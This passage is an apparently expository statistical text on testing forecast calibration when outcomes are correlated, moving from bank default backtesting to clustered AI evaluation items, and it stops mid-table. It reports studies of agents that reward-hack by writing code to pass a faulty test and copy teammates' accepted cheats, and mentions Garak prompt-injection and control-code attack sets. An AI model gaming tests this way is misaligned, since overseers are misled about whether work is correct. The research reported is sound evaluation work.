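Here X is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and ξᵢ is borrower i's own luck. X and all the ξᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The latent correlation r is the correlation between any two borrowers' financial conditions. A borrower defaults if Aᵢ is below t = Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the bank's forecast and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Since Aᵢ is standard normal, every borrower defaults with probability p, and the model describes a perfectly calibrated bank.

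In a year with a given X, borrowers default independently of one another, each with probability

p(X) = Φ( (t − √r · X) / √(1 − r) ).

With a forecast of 1% and a latent correlation of 0.05, this probability is 0.85% in a middling year (X = 0), 2.7% in a very bad one (X = −2) and 0.2% in a very good one (X = 2). In a large portfolio the borrowers' own luck averages out, so the observed default rate is almost exactly p(X), and its quantiles follow from those of X. A calibrated bank's default rate stays below

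q(α) = Φ( (√r · Φ⁻¹(α) + t) / √(1 − r) )

with probability α. For α = 95% this limit is 2.2%. If defaults were independent, the limit would shrink towards 1% as the bank added borrowers. In the one-factor model it stays at 2.2%, even with a million borrowers.

In Tasche's example of 1,000 borrowers, a 1% forecast and 19 defaults, a latent correlation of 5% raised the probability of 19 or more defaults from 0.7% to 11.1%. The higher figure is the binomial probability of 19 or more defaults at default rate p(X), averaged over the distribution of X. Most of the 11.1% comes from bad years, since p(X) itself reaches 1.9% whenever X is below −1.36, which happens in 8.7% of years. Chance variation among the 1,000 borrowers accounts for the rest.

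The table gives the largest number of defaults among 1,000 borrowers that Tasche regards as compatible with a 1% forecast.

| Latent correlation | 95% level | 99.9% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 15 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 24 or 25 | 50 or 47 |
| 0.2 | 39 or 42 | 148 or 118 |

The test rejects only above these values. If defaults are independent, the probability of 15 or more is 8.2%, and the probability of 16 or more is 4.8%. A bank gets a green light up to the first limit, yellow between the limits and red above the second. With 19 defaults, the light is yellow if the supervisor assumes independence and green if she assumes a latent correlation of 0.05.

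Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two approximations. One adjusts the formula for q(α) to account for the limited number of borrowers. The other fits a beta distribution with the right mean and variance. Tasche generally trusts the adjusted formula more at high confidence levels, because it approximates the tail of the distribution directly.

The higher limit makes the test less likely to reject calibrated banks, but also less likely to detect miscalibrated ones. Suppose the true default rate is 2%, twice the forecast. If defaults were independent, the count would exceed the lower limit of 15 in about 84% of years. With a latent correlation of 0.05, it would exceed the higher limit of 24 in only about 28% of years.

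### Latent correlation is not outcome correlation

The r in this model is not the intraclass correlation ρ in the design effect. The latent correlation describes the borrowers' financial conditions, which nobody observes directly, while ρ describes the defaults. Two borrowers may have related finances and still hardly ever default in the same year, because each of them has to fall below a very low threshold. The rarer the failure, the smaller the outcome correlation that a given latent correlation produces:

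| Failure rate | ρ if r = 0.05 | ρ if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.080 |
| 50% | 0.032 | 0.128 |

For Tasche's 1,000 borrowers, even a ρ of 0.004 gives a design effect of about 5, which raises the standard deviation of the number of defaults from 3.1 to 7.1.

Widening the normal curve by the design effect is simpler than using the one-factor model, and it works tolerably near the middle of the distribution. For 19 or more defaults it gives a probability of about 12%, close to the correct 11.1%. But it puts the 95% limit at about 22 defaults instead of 24, and the 99.9% limit at 32 instead of nearly 50. The design effect gets the variance right but misses the skew caused by a shared factor. This skew means many years have few defaults and a few years have very many, and a test at a strict level depends on those few years.

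Confusing the two correlations can also make a test too harsh. In the example of 500 items in 50 clusters of 10, with a failure rate of 10%, the outcome correlation ρ was 0.2. An analyst who enters 0.2 into the one-factor model as the latent correlation gets an outcome correlation of 0.08 and a design effect of 1.7 instead of 2.8. The correct latent correlation for those items is about 0.42.

### How the assumed correlation changes the verdict

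*Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) applied such tests to the loans that 45 European banks made to small and medium-sized companies between 2017 and 2024. In simulations with a latent correlation of 5%, the independence test wrongly rejected calibrated grades 10% to 37% of the time instead of 5%. The rate was highest for large grades with high default probabilities.

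On the real data, the test that assumes independence rejected 301 of 2,250 yearly results for individual grades. The rejected grades held 16.7% of the lending. One of them had 9,493 borrowers, a forecast default rate of 1.54% and 166 defaults, about 20 more than expected. Its z was 1.65, just above the one-sided limit of 1.645. This grade held about €29 billion of loans, so its rejection added 3.7 percentage points to the rejected share for 2023. With so many borrowers, an outcome correlation of 0.0001 would double the variance and reduce z to 1.17.

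Casellina and colleagues then corrected the test for correlation, and the rejected share of lending fell to between 2.9% and 3.5% under the assumptions they considered more realistic. These include a latent correlation of 5% to 10% and a strong tendency for bad years to follow bad years. In their model, the state of the economy is ψ times last year's state plus a new shock, with ψ = 0.8.

A test of a single year's defaults depends only on how much the economy varies from year to year, not on the order of good and bad years. In this model, ψ affects the test because a higher ψ also makes the economy more variable. With ψ = 0.8, the variance of X is 2.8 instead of 1, which raises the correlation between two borrowers' conditions in the same year from 5% to about 13%. Casellina and colleagues mention other versions of the model that hold the variance at 1, and explain that they chose theirs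 to show how long the tail can get. With ψ = 0.4, which inflates the variance much less, a latent correlation of 5% leaves 5.5% of lending rejected, which seems the fairer figure for that correlation.

With ψ still at 0.4, the test rejects 11.1% at a latent correlation of 0.01 and 3.5% at 0.10. The supervisor's conclusion depends heavily on this correlation, which eight years of data are too few to estimate. Tasche noticed the difficulty in 2003. He thought 0.05 suitable for Germany, took 0.24, the highest value in the Basel rules, as an upper limit, and suggested letting national supervisors choose the value.

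### Counting each year once

A supervisor with several years of data can avoid choosing a correlation. Tasche describes a test that treats each year's default rate as one observation, so that defaults within a year may be correlated in any way at all. The analyst computes the average default rate over T years and the standard deviation σ̂ of the yearly rates, and rejects the forecast q if

average default rate > q + (σ̂/√T) · Φ⁻¹(1 − α).

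The test accounts for a recession through σ̂, because a recession makes the yearly rates differ. The drawback is that thousands of borrowers yield only a handful of observations. Tasche simulated the test with five years of data and a forecast of 2%.

| True default rate | Rejected at the 1% level | Rejected at the 10% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 2.0% | 2.05% | 8.0% |
| 2.5% | 19.6% | 30.1% |
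| 5.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

If the true rate is 2.5%, a quarter higher than the forecast, the test at the 1% level misses the error four times out of five. It also rejects a correct forecast twice as often as it should, because five years are too few for the normal approximation. The usual fix is Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in σ̂, but it would raise the multiplier from 2.33 to 3.75 and reduce power further.

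The test assumes that the years are independent. Tasche found that the test's results still looked reasonable under weak dependence over time, but the dependence may not be weak. Casellina and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.4 between successive years in their data, and cite earlier estimates of about 0.8. If the correlation falls geometrically with the distance between years, five years of data provide about as much information as 2.6 independent years at a correlation of 0.4, and 1.4 at 0.8.

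Banks can get more default rates from the same period by starting a new one-year window every quarter. Five years then yield 17 windows instead of 5, but neighbouring windows share nine months, so a single default can count in up to four of them. Kurth and colleagues derive the correlation that this overlap creates and include it in the variance of the long-run average. They assume that different borrowers default independently, so their test corrects for counting the same borrower repeatedly but not for many borrowers defaulting together in a recession.

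Another multi-year test, which Casellina and colleagues take from earlier work by Blümke, uses only the second-highest default rate, so that one exceptional year can't decide the result. With a forecast of 1%, a latent correlation of 5% and eight years of data, the limit for that rate is 2.27%. A calibrated bank exceeds this limit in about 4.6% of years and has a 5% chance of doing so at least twice in eight years. This test also requires an assumed correlation, as well as independent years. With ψ = 0.4, it rejected calibrated grades in 11% to 12% of simulations.

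The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) warned that tests that allow for correlation detect only fairly obvious errors, even with the five years of data that the rules require. It also recomm

ends comparing a bank's ratings with those from other sources, because two banks' estimates for the same borrower can be compared without waiting for a recession. This comparison can't reveal an error that both banks share.

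### Calibration regression with clusters

The tests so far check one stated probability at a time. If the forecaster states many different ones, a regression can test them together and also indicate what kind of error she makes. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 proposed fitting

logit(πᵢ) = a + b · logit(pᵢ), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

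Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i and πᵢ is its actual probability. A calibrated forecaster has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. If b is less than 1, her probabilities are too extreme, and if b is 1 but a is positive, they are all too low.

Consider the forecaster who gave 100 items each a 10%, 40% and 80% chance of failure and saw 12, 41 and 68 of them fail. A logistic regression gives a = −0.20 and b = 0.75, so her forecasts were too extreme. To test both coefficients at once, the analyst computes

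W = (a, b − 1) V⁻¹ (a, b − 1)ᵀ,

where V is the covariance matrix of the two estimates. If the forecaster is calibrated, W approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the 5% threshold is 5.99. Under independence W is 8.2, so the test rejects her.

Clustering doesn't change a and b, but it makes the ordinary V too small. The analyst can replace V with a cluster-robust covariance matrix, which adds up the errors within each cluster before squaring them, as a clustered standard error does for an average. She has to know which items belong together, but she doesn't need to know the correlation or model the shared cause. If clustering doubled every entry of V, W would halve to 4.1 and the test would no longer reject. In the 500-item example, where every stated probability is 10%, the regression can estimate only the intercept, which is 0.30. Its standard error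 is 0.13 under independence and 0.22 with a design effect of 2.8, so z falls from 2.2 to 1.3, as in the simple test.

If a cluster contains items with both low and high stated probabilities, a shared shock shifts the intercept but largely cancels out of the slope, because it raises or lowers all the items' failure rates together. An evaluation whose templates each include easy and hard variants can therefore provide better evidence about whether a forecaster is too extreme than about whether she is too optimistic. If each template has only one level of difficulty, shared shocks no longer cancel out of the slope in this way.

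The method relies on many independent clusters and describes only average calibration. Medical researchers often also want to know how much calibration varies, for example between hospitals. According to *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025), there is no commonly accepted way to draw calibration curves for clustered data. One of the three methods it proposes is a regression with random effects, in which each hospital's curve varies around a common curve.

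The common curve of such a model describes a typical cluster, which differs from the average over clusters, so testing that curve against the diagonal can give the wrong answer. In the one-factor model, the default rate was 0.85% in a middling year but 1% on average. The difference is much larger in the 500-item example. If its template effects follow the one-factor model, with a separate factor for each template, the median template fails less than 5% of the time although 10% of all items fail. A forecaster who says 10% for every item is calibrated, but comparing her forecasts with the typical template would make her look far too pessimistic.

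### Forecasts made one after another

Correlated outcomes are not a problem for a calibration test if the forecaster learns each outcome before she makes the next forecast and uses it. For instance, rainy days tend to follow rainy days, but a good forecaster raises tomorrow's probability of rain if it is raining today, so her errors are not correlated even though the outcomes are.

Suppose a forecaster states the probability πⱼ of each event j given everything known just before it, including the outcome of an earlier event i. When she makes forecast j, the earlier error Yᵢ − πᵢ is already fixed, and the error Yⱼ − πⱼ averages zero whatever has happened so far. The product of the two errors therefore also averages zero, so the covariances that the ordinary tests leave out are zero.

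Lai and colleagues describe a general test that Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid built on this fact in 1993. Under some regularity conditions, the statistic

Σ ξᵢ(Yᵢ − πᵢ) / √( Σ ξᵢ² πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) )

is approximately standard normal for a calibrated forecaster, with no assumption that the events are independent. The analyst can choose any weights ξᵢ, provided that each depends only on what was known before event i. If all the weights are 1, this is the simple z-test, and with weights of 1 − 2πᵢ it is Spiegelhalter's test. The ordinary formulas thus hold for sequential forecasts after all.

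Weights of 0 and 1 select a subset of events, such as all days after a storm. Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who updates coherently must expect her average forecast to match the observed frequency in the long run on every subset selected this way. The weights may also come from a rival's forecasts. The test then checks whether the rival noticed something she missed.

Correlated outcomes cause a problem when the forecaster has to state all her probabilities in advance. For example, two items from the same cluster might each have a 10% chance of failing, with ρ = 0.2, so that both fail 2.8% of the time. A forecaster who states both probabilities at the start gives 10% for each. One who sees the first result before forecasting the second gives 10% for the first item, then 28% for the second if the first failed or 8% if it passed. Both forecasters are calibrated. The table shows the product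 of each forecaster's errors on the two items (outcome minus forecast) in each case.

| First item, second item | Probability | Product of errors, both forecast at the start | Product of errors, one after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, fail | 0.028 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648 |
| Fail, pass | 0.072 | 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09 | 0.9 × (−0.28) = −0.252 |
| Pass, fail | 0.072 | (−0.1) × 0.9 = −0.09 | (−0.1) × 0.92 = −0.092 |
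| Pass, pass | 0.828 | (−0.1) × (−0.1) = 0.01 | (−0.1) × (−0.08) = 0.008 |
| Average | | 0.018 | 0 |

The 0.018 is the covariance ρp(1 − p), which the ordinary tests omit. Most evaluation items are like the pair whose outcomes were both forecast at the start. A model usually answers hundreds of questions without feedback on which answers were right, and the forecaster predicts its failure rate before the run. Grading the answers one at a time doesn't change this, because the relevant information is what the forecaster knew when she made each forecast.

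Bank loans combine both situations. All the borrowers in one year belong to a single batch, but a bank that revises its probabilities every January has seen last year's defaults. If it uses them fully, its errors in different years are uncorrelated and the yearly test is valid. If it keeps the same long-run probability through good and bad times, its errors may well be correlated across years.

Statisticians who work on weather and economic forecasts have built this distinction into their definitions. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, call it unrealistic in most forecasting to assume that pairs of forecasts and outcomes are independent, and they define calibration relative to what was known at the time. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) assumes independent data in its discussion of tests and refers to their work for the dependent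 case. To check forecasts of quantities such as temperature, statisticians usually take the probability that the forecaster gave to values at or below the one that occurred. These probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) proves that, if the forecaster is calibrated in a suitably strong sense, each of these probabilities is also independent of the others and of all earlier forecasts and observations.

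The same paper provides a test for repeated forecasts of a single event, such as the 95 daily forecasts for the House that Morris scored against one result. The forecasts' errors against the final result are almost perfectly correlated. But a calibrated forecaster's next forecast should on average equal her current one, so her revisions can be evidence about her calibration even though there is only one outcome.

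### Betting against a forecaster

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops sequential tests that an analyst can stop at any time. The tests use e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if the forecaster is calibrated. An e-value is like the payout of a one-dollar bet against the forecaster at her own odds. Suppose she gives an item a 10% chance of failing and the analyst suspects 15%. He can make a bet that pays 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 dollars if the item fails and 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 dollars if it passes. If her 10% is correct, the bet returns one dollar on average.

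If the forecaster gives her forecasts one item at a time, the analyst can reinvest his winnings, so the payouts multiply. If she is calibrated, he has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one dollar into 20, so he can reject the claim that she is calibrated as soon as he gets there. With an ordinary p-value, the chance of wrongly rejecting that claim can exceed 5% if he keeps checking the data and stops when the result looks bad. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who plans to evaluate a new model after a year. If she notices a strong bias after six months, a standard test at that point is no longer valid, but if she waits, a later bias in the opposite direction may hide the first one.

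Multiplying is legitimate only if each outcome is known before the next forecast. Forecasts for several days ahead break this condition, because the forecaster issues new ones while earlier ones are still open. For forecasts three days ahead, Arnold and colleagues split the series into three, each containing every third forecast, multiply the payouts within each series and average the three products. (Stopping early then takes some extra care.)

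A batch of 500 items forecast all at once is the extreme case. Every series contains a single item, so the analyst can only average. With 65 failures, the average payout of the bet above is 1.02, while multiplying would have given 4.4. A bolder bet would not help. At a forecast of 10%, no bet on one item can pay more than 10, so the average cannot reach 20 even if all 500 items fail. This limit is correct if nothing is known about how the items depend on each other, because 500 items that always fail together would all fail 10% of the time under a correct forecast of 10%.

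Knowing the clusters helps because an analyst can then average e-values within each cluster, where items may depend on each other in any way, and multiply the averages across clusters that are independent. With 50 clusters of 10 and the same bet, 65 failures would give an e-value of at most 2.3, still far from 20. This test needs no estimate of ρ and no normal approximation, but the analyst must draw the cluster boundaries correctly.

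## Which AI evaluation items fail together, and how can one tell?

Bank supervisors know which defaults belong to the same year, but AI evaluations often lack such a label because items can share a source that nobody recorded. Two prompts may be versions of one template, one grader may score both answers, or the agents working on two tasks may read each other's code.

### Similar prompts and repeated answers

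Test authors often write one prompt and then vary it. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) studied four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a program that scans language models for security weaknesses. One set asks for terminal control codes that can disrupt other software. Another hides an instruction in a text the model must translate into French. For each set, people had grouped the prompts they considered related.

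Llewellyn and colleagues then predicted how often each prompt would succeed against a small model, Mamba-2.8B. Using a separate success rate for each group, rather than one for all prompts, reduced the prediction error by 72% for the control codes but only 16% for the translation attack, so related wording mattered much more for the control codes.

Evaluators also give a model the same prompt several times, because its answers vary. Llewellyn and colleagues ran every prompt 25 times on each of two models. Their ordinary confidence intervals seem to treat each prompt's success rate as one observation, so their width indicates how much the prompts differ. The widths imply a correlation between answers to the same prompt of about 0.5 for the control codes and roughly 0.1 for the other three sets, compared with 0.258 in *Who Gets Named*. At a correlation of 0.5, 25 answers to the same prompt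 give about as much information as two independent answers.

### Graders that repeat their mistakes

Many evaluators have a language model rate each answer several times. Averaging these ratings removes only the errors they don't share. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested this with seven open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer or, in one condition where it didn't see the reference, whether the answer was correct. Each model rated 250 answers ten times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 52,500 ratings. People had already labelled every answer as correct or incorrect.

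Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers. Otherwise, even a perfect grader's ratings would look highly correlated, because it would accept every correct answer and reject every incorrect one all ten times. On the 150 answers from the easier part of the benchmark, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and adding more ratings could not have raised this above two.

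If ρ is 0.7, a grader that wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect answers has a 73% chance of repeating any such mistake when it grades the same answer again.

Consistent ratings can easily be mistaken for accurate ones. A standard statistical model estimates a grader's error rates from repeated ratings, without human labels. It assumes that errors are independent, in which case a grader that gives the same verdict ten times is almost certainly right. When Zhang and Martinez applied the model to 42 combinations of grader, instructions and dataset, it underestimated the total error rate in all 42, and its 95% intervals for the rate of false acceptances never contained the true value.

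They replaced it with a beta-binomial model, in which each answer has its own probability of acceptance and ρ measures how much these probabilities vary. On the easier answers, the new intervals contained the true rate of false acceptances in 19 of 21 cases. But the intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average, so ten ratings per answer were often too few to estimate the grader's error rate precisely.

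Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. In a simulation with ρ = 0.9, the majority of ten ratings classified 86.5% of the answers correctly, the same share as a single rating. An evaluator with money for 5,000 ratings would usually learn more by grading 5,000 answers once than 500 answers ten times.

These figures concern repeated ratings of the same answer. A grader may also make the same mistake on many different answers, for instance by rejecting an unusual number format. Those items then fail together, and rating them again repeats the mistake.

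### Agents that copy one another

Items can also become correlated during the test if agents see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Its instructions were not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if its code passed the faulty test.

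Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose a test uses teams of 16, one team in ten sees an accepted cheat at the start, and the agents then cheat at these rates. Overall, 13% of agents would cheat, and the intraclass correlation would be 0.64. Each team would provide about as much information as 1.5 independent agents.

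Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Each network included one agent planted to always cheat and 64 planted to never cheat. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

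Some of the gap between 44% and 2% may come from the problems rather than the neighbours, because on another problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid's experiments with planted records are stronger evidence of copying. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the share of cheating agents from 44% to 96%. The share was probably already as high as 44% because the agents knew that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that information alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 who saw only an empty record.

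The correlation also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so copying would not make its failures cluster.

An analyst can't cut such a network into smaller independent clusters, because every agent's neighbours have neighbours of their own. The networks provide at most 12 independent observations, however many agents they contain. Testing each agent alone would restore independence, but it would give the 7% for isolated agents, which is a poor forecast for a team.

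### Estimating ρ by analysis of variance

If the clusters are known, the analyst can estimate ρ by comparing how much failure rates differ between clusters with how much outcomes differ within them. For C clusters of m items, analysis of variance uses the two quantities

MSB = m Σ (ȳⱼ − ȳ)² / (C − 1) and MSW = Σ (yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ)² / (C(m − 1)).

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if item i in cluster j fails and 0 otherwise, ȳⱼ is the failure rate in cluster j, and ȳ is the overall rate. The first sum runs over clusters and the second over all items. If items in the same cluster are no more alike than items in different clusters, MSB and MSW are equal on average.

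Medical statisticians estimate the variance between clusters as (MSB − MSW)/m and the variance within them as MSW, as *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* explains. Since ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, the estimate is

ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1) · MSW).

Of the 500 items from 50 templates, 65 failed. If 30 templates had no failures, seven had two each, seven had three each and six had five each, then MSB is 0.319 and MSW is 0.091, so ρ̂ is 0.20. The formula also performs well for yes-or-no outcomes, according to *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, though it may look better suited to continuous measurements.

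For a calibration test, the analyst should apply the formula to the forecast errors yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ instead of the outcomes. This makes no difference in the example because every forecast is 10%.

Some software instead fits a logistic regression with random effects and reports σ_b²/(σ_b² + π²/3), where σ_b² is the variance of the cluster effects. This is a latent correlation, like the r in the one-factor model, so using it to compute the design effect would give too large a value.

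*How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that the estimate of ρ is often very imprecise when there are few clusters. For normally distributed outcomes, the standard error in the example would be about 0.05 with 50 templates and 0.11 with ten, and it is larger when failures are rare. For yes-or-no outcomes, ρ also depends on how common the outcome is, so an estimate from a test with many failures may not apply to a test with few. If nothing fails, MSB and MSW are both zero and the formula is undefined. ρ̂ also can't reveal an error common to every item, because such an error raises all the clusters' failure rates together.

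### Tiny correlations in large categories

Benchmarks with large categories can have the same problem as large loan portfolios. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) used analysis of variance to estimate ρ for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The paper took the ten best models on a public leaderboard and compared each with the next. The outcome for each question was the difference between the two models' scores, so ρ measured how much one model's advantage was concentrated in certain subjects.

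The median ρ over the nine pairs was 0.001, which would raise the variance by less than 1% in clusters of ten items. But an MMLU-Pro subject has about 859 questions on average, so the median design effect was 1.88. A ρ of about 1/m doubles the variance when clusters have m items.

The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 percentage points. If questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap with 80% probability. But ρ was 0.036 for this pair, which gives a design effect of 31.5, so with the clustering it would take 13,621 questions. The benchmark has only 12,032, equivalent to about 380 independent questions for this comparison.

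The benchmark was too small to reliably separate four of the nine pairs without the correction, and six with it. Since there are only 14 subjects, Kotawala also resampled them to see how much ρ could vary. For the fourth and fifth models, ρ ranged from 0.021 to 0.044, which puts the design effect between 19 and 39. Even so, at least five pairs remained unresolved in 99.9% of the resamples.

### When nobody recorded the clusters

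Analysis of variance and clustered standard errors both require a list of clusters, and many benchmarks come without one. Llewellyn and colleagues infer the clusters from the text of the prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The method draws a possible number of clusters at random and merges the most similar prompts until that many groups remain.
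3. It assumes that all prompts in a group have the same probability of success and calculates how well this grouping explains the observed results.
4. It averages the success rates over the groups, counting each group equally, and repeats the procedure for many possible numbers of clusters. Groupings that explain the results better get more weight.

The four Garak sets contained 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as inferred clusters. Llewellyn and colleagues conclude that existing methods overstate the number of independent samples by this factor.

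That conclusion equates the effective sample size with the number of clusters, which is correct only if items in the same cluster always have the same outcome. In the example with 50 templates of ten items, counting clusters would suggest that the sample size is overstated by a factor of 10, but with ρ = 0.2 the correct factor is 2.8. If the inferred clusters are right, the factors of 1.3 to 5.6 are therefore best read as upper limits.

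Similar wording helps identify items that fail together only if similar prompts have correlated outcomes. Llewellyn and colleagues found clusters in the text of all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks they examined, but their analysis used only the wording, not the results. Similar prompts don't always have correlated outcomes. In Noonan's experiment with SQuAD 2.0, for example, raw scores were almost uncorrelated among questions about the same paragraph.

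The results on Garak are better evidence because Llewellyn and colleagues checked predictions on prompts they had held out. Grouping prompts by their embeddings reduced the prediction error on Mamba-2.8B by 73% for the control codes, slightly more than grouping them by hand did. For the translation attack, it reduced the error by only 4%.

A method that groups prompts by topic could make the opposite error, placing related prompts in different clusters and treating them as independent. For example, requests for malware and for forged documents have little wording in common, but they may succeed together if both use the same trick to get past a model's safeguards.

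Counting each cluster equally also changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose a test has 90 variants of one attack, which succeed half the time, and ten unrelated attacks that never succeed. The success rate is 45% averaged over prompts, but 4.5% averaged over the 11 clusters. For the control codes on Mamba-2.8B, counting clusters equally lowered the success rate from 31% to 26% with the inferred clusters, and to 20% with the groups that people drew up.

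Equal weights suit an analyst who wants to know how many kinds of attack work, but not one who wants to know how often the listed prompts work. A calibration test can use equal or unequal weights, provided that the analyst applies the same weights to the forecasts and the outcomes and fixes them before seeing the results. The method of Llewellyn and colleagues does not fully fix the weights in advance, because the results help determine the number of clusters.

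The confidence intervals corrected for dependence were narrower than the ordinary ones for all eight combinations of model and prompt set, although one would expect the correction to widen them. For the control codes on Mamba-2.8B, the ordinary interval ran from 22% to 40% and the corrected one from 24% to 28%.

This results from the third and fourth steps. Because all prompts in a cluster share one success rate, 25 runs of each prompt measure that rate precisely, which makes the average over the clusters precise too. The interval leaves out how much the average would change with a different set of clusters. For example, if five kinds of attack always fail and five succeed exactly half the time, the average over these ten is 25% with no uncertainty, but a different ten might easily have averaged 10% or 40%.

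### Choosing the grouping to fit the claim

The narrow interval is appropriate for a claim about those ten kinds of attack but far too narrow for a claim about attacks in general. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) make this point for economics in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, where they argue that correlation within clusters does not by itself require a correction. If a researcher draws people at random from a whole country to estimate average income, the ordinary standard error is correct, even though people in the same region have similar incomes. A correction is needed if the researcher first draws only some of the regions the claim is meant to cover. The researcher can't tell from the data whether this happened, so that information "must come from outside the sample".

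A simulation in the 2017 version of their paper shows how much an unnecessary clustering correction can inflate the standard error. The treatment had an effect of +1 in half of 100 groups and −1 in the other half, and the sample included people from every group. The clustered standard error for the average effect was 0.100, while the correct one was 0.004.

In an AI evaluation, the clusters might be subjects, templates or scenarios. If the claim covers only the ones in the test, they are fixed, and differences between them add no uncertainty to the average. If it reaches beyond them, they are a sample. When a test includes a fraction f of the templates that the claim covers, and a random selection of the possible variants of each, the variance of the observed failure rate is

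Var = (1 − ρ) · p(1 − p)/n + (1 − f) · ρ · p(1 − p)/C.

If f is close to 0, this is the design-effect formula. If f is 1, the second term disappears. The table applies the formula to the 65 failures among 500 items, with a forecast of 10% and ρ = 0.2.

| What the claim covers | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|
| Other variants of the same 50 templates | 1.2 points | 2.5 |
| 100 templates, of which the test includes half | 1.8 points | 1.7 |
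| An unlimited number of similar templates | 2.2 points | 1.3 |

The same failures are good evidence that 10% was too low for these 50 templates, but not that it was too low for templates of this kind in general. The last two rows also assume that the author picked the templates at random. Authors usually write the templates that occur to them, and no standard error accounts for the kinds of prompt they didn't think of.

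The number of unresolved pairs in Kotawala's comparison of models depends on the same choice. The uncorrected count of four is appropriate for a claim about MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, but six is better for a claim about academic knowledge in general.

Yang and Chen (2026) found in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that the sampling unit can matter even more. They studied companies that privately test several variants of a model and publish only the best score. Luck inflates that score less if the variants' scores tend to rise and fall together, so they measured the correlation between the scores of five variants of a small model. This correlation is between models, not items. Each score was the average of two benchmarks: MMLU, with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, with 1,319 mathematics problems.

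The correlation was 0.46 when Yang and Chen resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole MMLU subjects. With individual questions, 91% of the chance variation in the average came from GSM8K, the smaller benchmark, where the variants often disagreed. Resampling whole subjects presumably makes the MMLU score vary much more, and the variants mostly got the same MMLU questions right. Both figures are correct, but the first applies to new questions on the same subjects and the second to new subjects as well.

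Since the grouping can change the verdict, the analyst should choose it before seeing the results. Kotawala tried several groupings besides subject. Splitting each subject in half, even though the halves are related, reduced the unresolved pairs from six to five because smaller clusters have a smaller design effect. Grouping questions by difficulty left all nine pairs unresolved. But he had measured difficulty by how well the same ten models did, so the results defined the clusters, and benchmarks are not built by sampling difficulty levels at random.

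## How do clustered standard errors and cluster resampling work, and when do they fail?

After choosing the clusters, an analyst can correct an error bar without first estimating ρ. The formula for a clustered standard error uses the covariance between items in the same cluster, estimated directly from the results. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters and gives nearly the same standard error. Both methods work well with fifty clusters but are unreliable when there are only five.

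### The clustered standard error on a small example

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed, for language models. If sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average over all n items, then

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j from the same cluster. A pair increases the standard error if both scores are on the same side of the average and decreases it if they are on opposite sides. The method leaves out pairs from different clusters because it assumes that clusters are independent.

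Suppose a reading test has three passages with four questions each, and the model answers half of the questions correctly.

| Passage | Scores | Sum of deviations from 0.5 | Sum of squares | Sum over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
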